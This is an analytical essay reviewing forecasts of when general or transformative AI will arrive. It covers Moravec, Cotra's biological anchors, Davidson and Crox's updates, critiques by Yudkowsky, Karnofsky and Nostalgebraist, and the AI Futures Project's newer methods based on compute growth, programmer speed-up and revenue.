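In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain at $10^{13}$ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and strong AI to arrive with them. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) points out that Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, which reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive with it.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Date |
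|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Strong AI | about 2010 |
| Moravec | 1999 | General AI | 2040 |
| Kurzweil; Shane Legg | about 2000 | General AI | late 2020s |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | about 2040 |
| Davidson | 2023 | Automation of the whole economy | 2040 to 2043 |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | 2025 | General AI | 2034 |
| John Crox, updating Davidson | 2025 | Automation of the whole economy | about 2030 |

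Several of these dates come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Legg went on to co-found DeepMind. The date Cotra gave in 2020 is the median of a very wide distribution, which Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) summarises as a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the required compute but added a feedback loop, in which AI systems that can do part of AI research speed up the rest.

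Only the first forecast in the table has come due, and it failed. AI Futures Project still considers the method's record surprisingly good, because Moravec's second date and those of Kurzweil and Legg look better today than what most of their contemporaries would probably have said. For now, those dates look better only in that they agree with current forecasts, which may also be wrong.

### The growth rates

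In 2025 Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Alexander used the comparison in February 2026 to explain why Cotra's forecast date had come to seem too late. According to his essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

About three quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. The rest came from physical compute. The expected 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute implied 2.8-fold growth in physical compute (3.6 divided by 1.3), but the measured growth in physical compute was, coincidentally, also 3.6-fold.

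Cotra had based her figure mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that training a model to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than training the original had. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra chose a lower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like AlexNet's, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system.

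With physical growth held at 2.8-fold, the worked example shows how much each decision cost her:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Date for $10^{35}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.6 | 2042 |
| 1.7 (the AlexNet study) | 4.7 | 2038 |
| 3 (measured later) | 8.3 | 2033 |

Cotra's downward adjustment added about four years to her forecast, and relying on AlexNet added about five. Alexander explains that the measured pace of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

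The threefold figure is fairly rough. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of between about three- and fourfold a year. Studies of how much less compute newer models need to match an older model's test scores can give much higher rates, up to 16- to 26-fold a year for some scores. One reason is that a small model can learn from a larger one's output, so matching a score takes less compute than reaching it first.

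Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with the measured growth rates, but those rates account for only part of the change from 2040. By Crox's figures, the model assumed 2.5-fold growth and the measured rate was about 12-fold. He found that the faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034. He also cut the compute required for full automation with 2022 methods from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, which alone moved the date to 2032. Together, the two changes moved it to late 2028. His overall estimate of 2030 also allows for growth to slow as training runs become too expensive.

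Crox based the lower requirement on estimates of AI's abilities rather than on the brain. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research, and combined this with Davidson's estimate that going from 1 per cent to 100 per cent takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. He admitted that the 2.5 per cent was hard to support with evidence, and explored values from 1 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026. That scenario has almost certainly failed. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

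### Yudkowsky: the anchors carry no information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* as a dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He says that the arrival of general AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind takes at that level of knowledge. In his view, Moravec had a good graph of available compute but knew almost nothing about the other two factors.

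Yudkowsky doesn't think the brain can show how much compute general AI needs, because brains and chips use compute so differently. A chip can imitate a thousand parallel steps by doing them one after another, but a thousand slow neurons can't imitate a thousand fast steps that each depend on the last. Chips are also precise, while neurons have to work around noise. He was confident that someone who really understood minds could build one that needs fewer operations than the brain usefully performs.

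Cotra's estimates included the compute needed for training, which Moravec's did not. But she based them on the learning methods of 2020, and Yudkowsky doubted that those methods would produce general AI at all. He suspected that if the GPT design were scaled up to the size of a brain, its abilities would level off not far beyond GPT-3's.

This last prediction has fared badly. Today's models are well past GPT-4, and they are still mostly transformers that learn by small adjustments to their weights. Alexander concludes that no new paradigm has appeared and that progress has stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. Some of his critics argue that models which reason at length before answering are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. They cite GPT-5, which probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times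 as much as the one before. One reply is that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

Yudkowsky has, however, done better than Cotra on dates so far. He expected general AI sooner than she did, and once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Forecasts have since moved towards his view, mainly, it seems, because the existing approach improved faster than Cotra expected rather than because a new one replaced it.

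He also found her answer suspiciously conventional, because her median of 30 years ahead matched "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that people always predict strong AI 30 years ahead. Karnofsky replied that the rule fits past forecasts only loosely. In the table of dates, the time between a forecast and the date it predicted ranges from about 5 to 41 years.

A reader of Alexander's 2026 essay suggested that social pressure may have shaped the result, and that with a better figure for algorithmic progress Cotra would just have adjusted something else. Alexander answered that she had little freedom because there was only one suitable study of algorithmic progress at the time. The reader's suspicion is hard to test. But Cotra said that her 2022 revision came mostly from further thought and conversation, not from new events, so a reasonable version of the model could probably have given an earlier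 date in 2020.

### Karnofsky: an upper bound

Karnofsky defended the report by arguing that it gives a bound on the date without trying to pinpoint it. Once someone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have done it or found a cheaper way. On this reading, Yudkowsky's claim that a machine could need far less compute than a brain is not an objection, because it only makes an earlier date more likely.

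Yudkowsky replied that such a bound holds only if the brute-force method works. Moravec's figure of $10^{13}$ operations per second, for example, failed as an upper bound on the hardware in 2008 because nobody had the software to go with it. Karnofsky granted that the exact GPT design might not be enough, but thought something fairly close to it probably would be, given enough compute and decades of further work.

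Six years of progress have made Karnofsky's upper bound more plausible but can't confirm it, and it would fail only if its date passed without general AI. If general AI arrives in 2030, the bound will have been correct but not much use to anyone who had to prepare, since Cotra's distribution gave less than a 10 per cent chance of its coming that early. She also suggested reading her distribution as a rough central estimate, because she thought the reasons to expect earlier and later dates were about equally strong. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a better defence of the method than of the date most people took from it.

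### Nostalgebraist: a few growth assumptions

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model depended essentially on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper for decades. With enough growth, any compute requirement becomes affordable, even that of re-running evolution. Someone discussing his post worked out from his figures that about three orders of magnitude of extra compute raised the model's probability of transformative AI from 34 to 52 per cent, and about four more raised it to 78. That is about 6 percentage points per order of magnitude, as expected from a model that spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude.

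Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about chip prices, because general AI seems likely to arrive before those prices stop falling. But Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one study of image classifiers, and this assumption turned out to matter most.

His general worry now applies to spending. Crox estimated that spending on training grows about 2.5-fold a year and FLOP per dollar only 35 to 60 per cent, so most of the growth in physical compute comes from larger budgets. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and is growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, it would reach about $2.6 trillion in three more years. If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold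 a year, each order of magnitude of effective compute would take about two years instead of one. It could well take longer, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

Another criticism is that Cotra treated some of these growth assumptions as more certain than they were. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that properly accounting for uncertainty in each input would make her distribution much wider, perhaps so wide that the model would hardly narrow anyone's view of when AI will arrive. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also thought the model was overconfident, because it used single values for how quickly algorithms improve and compute prices fall. He correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data.

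### Whether the requirement was right

Cotra's growth rates were wrong, but nobody can tell yet whether her brain-based requirement was right, because no one has built a system that is generally accepted as general AI.

Scott Alexander thinks Ajeya Cotra's anchors match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, though he calls this a subjective impression. He also notes that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her forecast date, although that central estimate could still be wrong.

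The next few years will provide some evidence. If the largest training runs of mid-2026 used about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, as the trend suggests, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, their effective compute was

$$2.5 \times 10^{27} \times 3^6 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{30} \text{ FLOP}$$

in 2020 terms. With continued 10.7-fold growth, the largest runs would pass Cotra's median for short horizons, $10^{31}$ FLOP, in 2027. They would pass the medium-horizon median of $3 \times 10^{34}$ in 2030 or 2031, and the long-horizon median of $10^{38}$ around 2034.

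If one of those dates passes without general AI, that will count against the corresponding median, but not decisively. Researchers measure algorithmic gains on tasks that models can already do, and the gains may be smaller for abilities they still lack. The arrival of general AI in 2030 would not show that the brain was the right guide either, because Crox reached the same date from a guess about how much research AI could already do.

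### What forecasters use now

Davidson's original model and GATE both take their compute requirement from Cotra's anchors. The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute but has dropped the brain as a benchmark, because it thinks trends in AI capabilities are better evidence of how much compute is needed. Its model mainly predicts when an AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder.

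In the December 2025 version, the date depends on how quickly models are progressing to longer software tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his median for an Automated Coder at mid-2032, after adding more than a year for data shortages and possible mistakes in the model. He gave a 10 per cent chance that it would come before mid-2027 and the same chance that it would come after 2085. That range still spans almost 60 years, even though the milestone is narrower than Cotra's.

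Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a coding team. The model's forecast date also depends on whether each doubling of task length takes less additional effective compute than the last. When one reader set every doubling to take the same amount, the date moved to 2042.

In 2026 the project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work $u$ times as fast with AI as without it, and $u - 1$ doubles every $d$ months, then the time until the speed-up reaches 20 is

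$$d \times \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{u - 1} \text{ months}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, estimated a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, which gives 21 months. The present speed-up is the weakest part of this estimate. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With the same doubling time, a speed-up of 1.04 gives 44 months and a speed-up of 4 gives 13 months.

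People outside the companies would find it hard to get much better evidence. METR (2026) notes that people are more likely to report cases in which AI helped research than cases in which it did not. Outsiders could instead check whether models are improving faster than before, but they would have to separate AI's contribution from that of human researchers and extra compute, and the evidence would appear only after the improved models exist.

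Revenue is easier to measure. In late 2025 the leading AI company's revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. AI Futures Project gives this calculation some weight but points out that every earlier technology boom levelled off. In its 2026 model, it instead links revenue to AI capabilities and considers how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

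The group also compares events with *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. It projected that, at that pace and with slower growth in compute and staff, coding would be fully automated in mid-2028 and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) would arrive in mid-2030. By mid-2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 per cent.

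Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on task length, programmer speed-up and revenue gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the settings for all three methods himself, and the group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured the dates they already expected.
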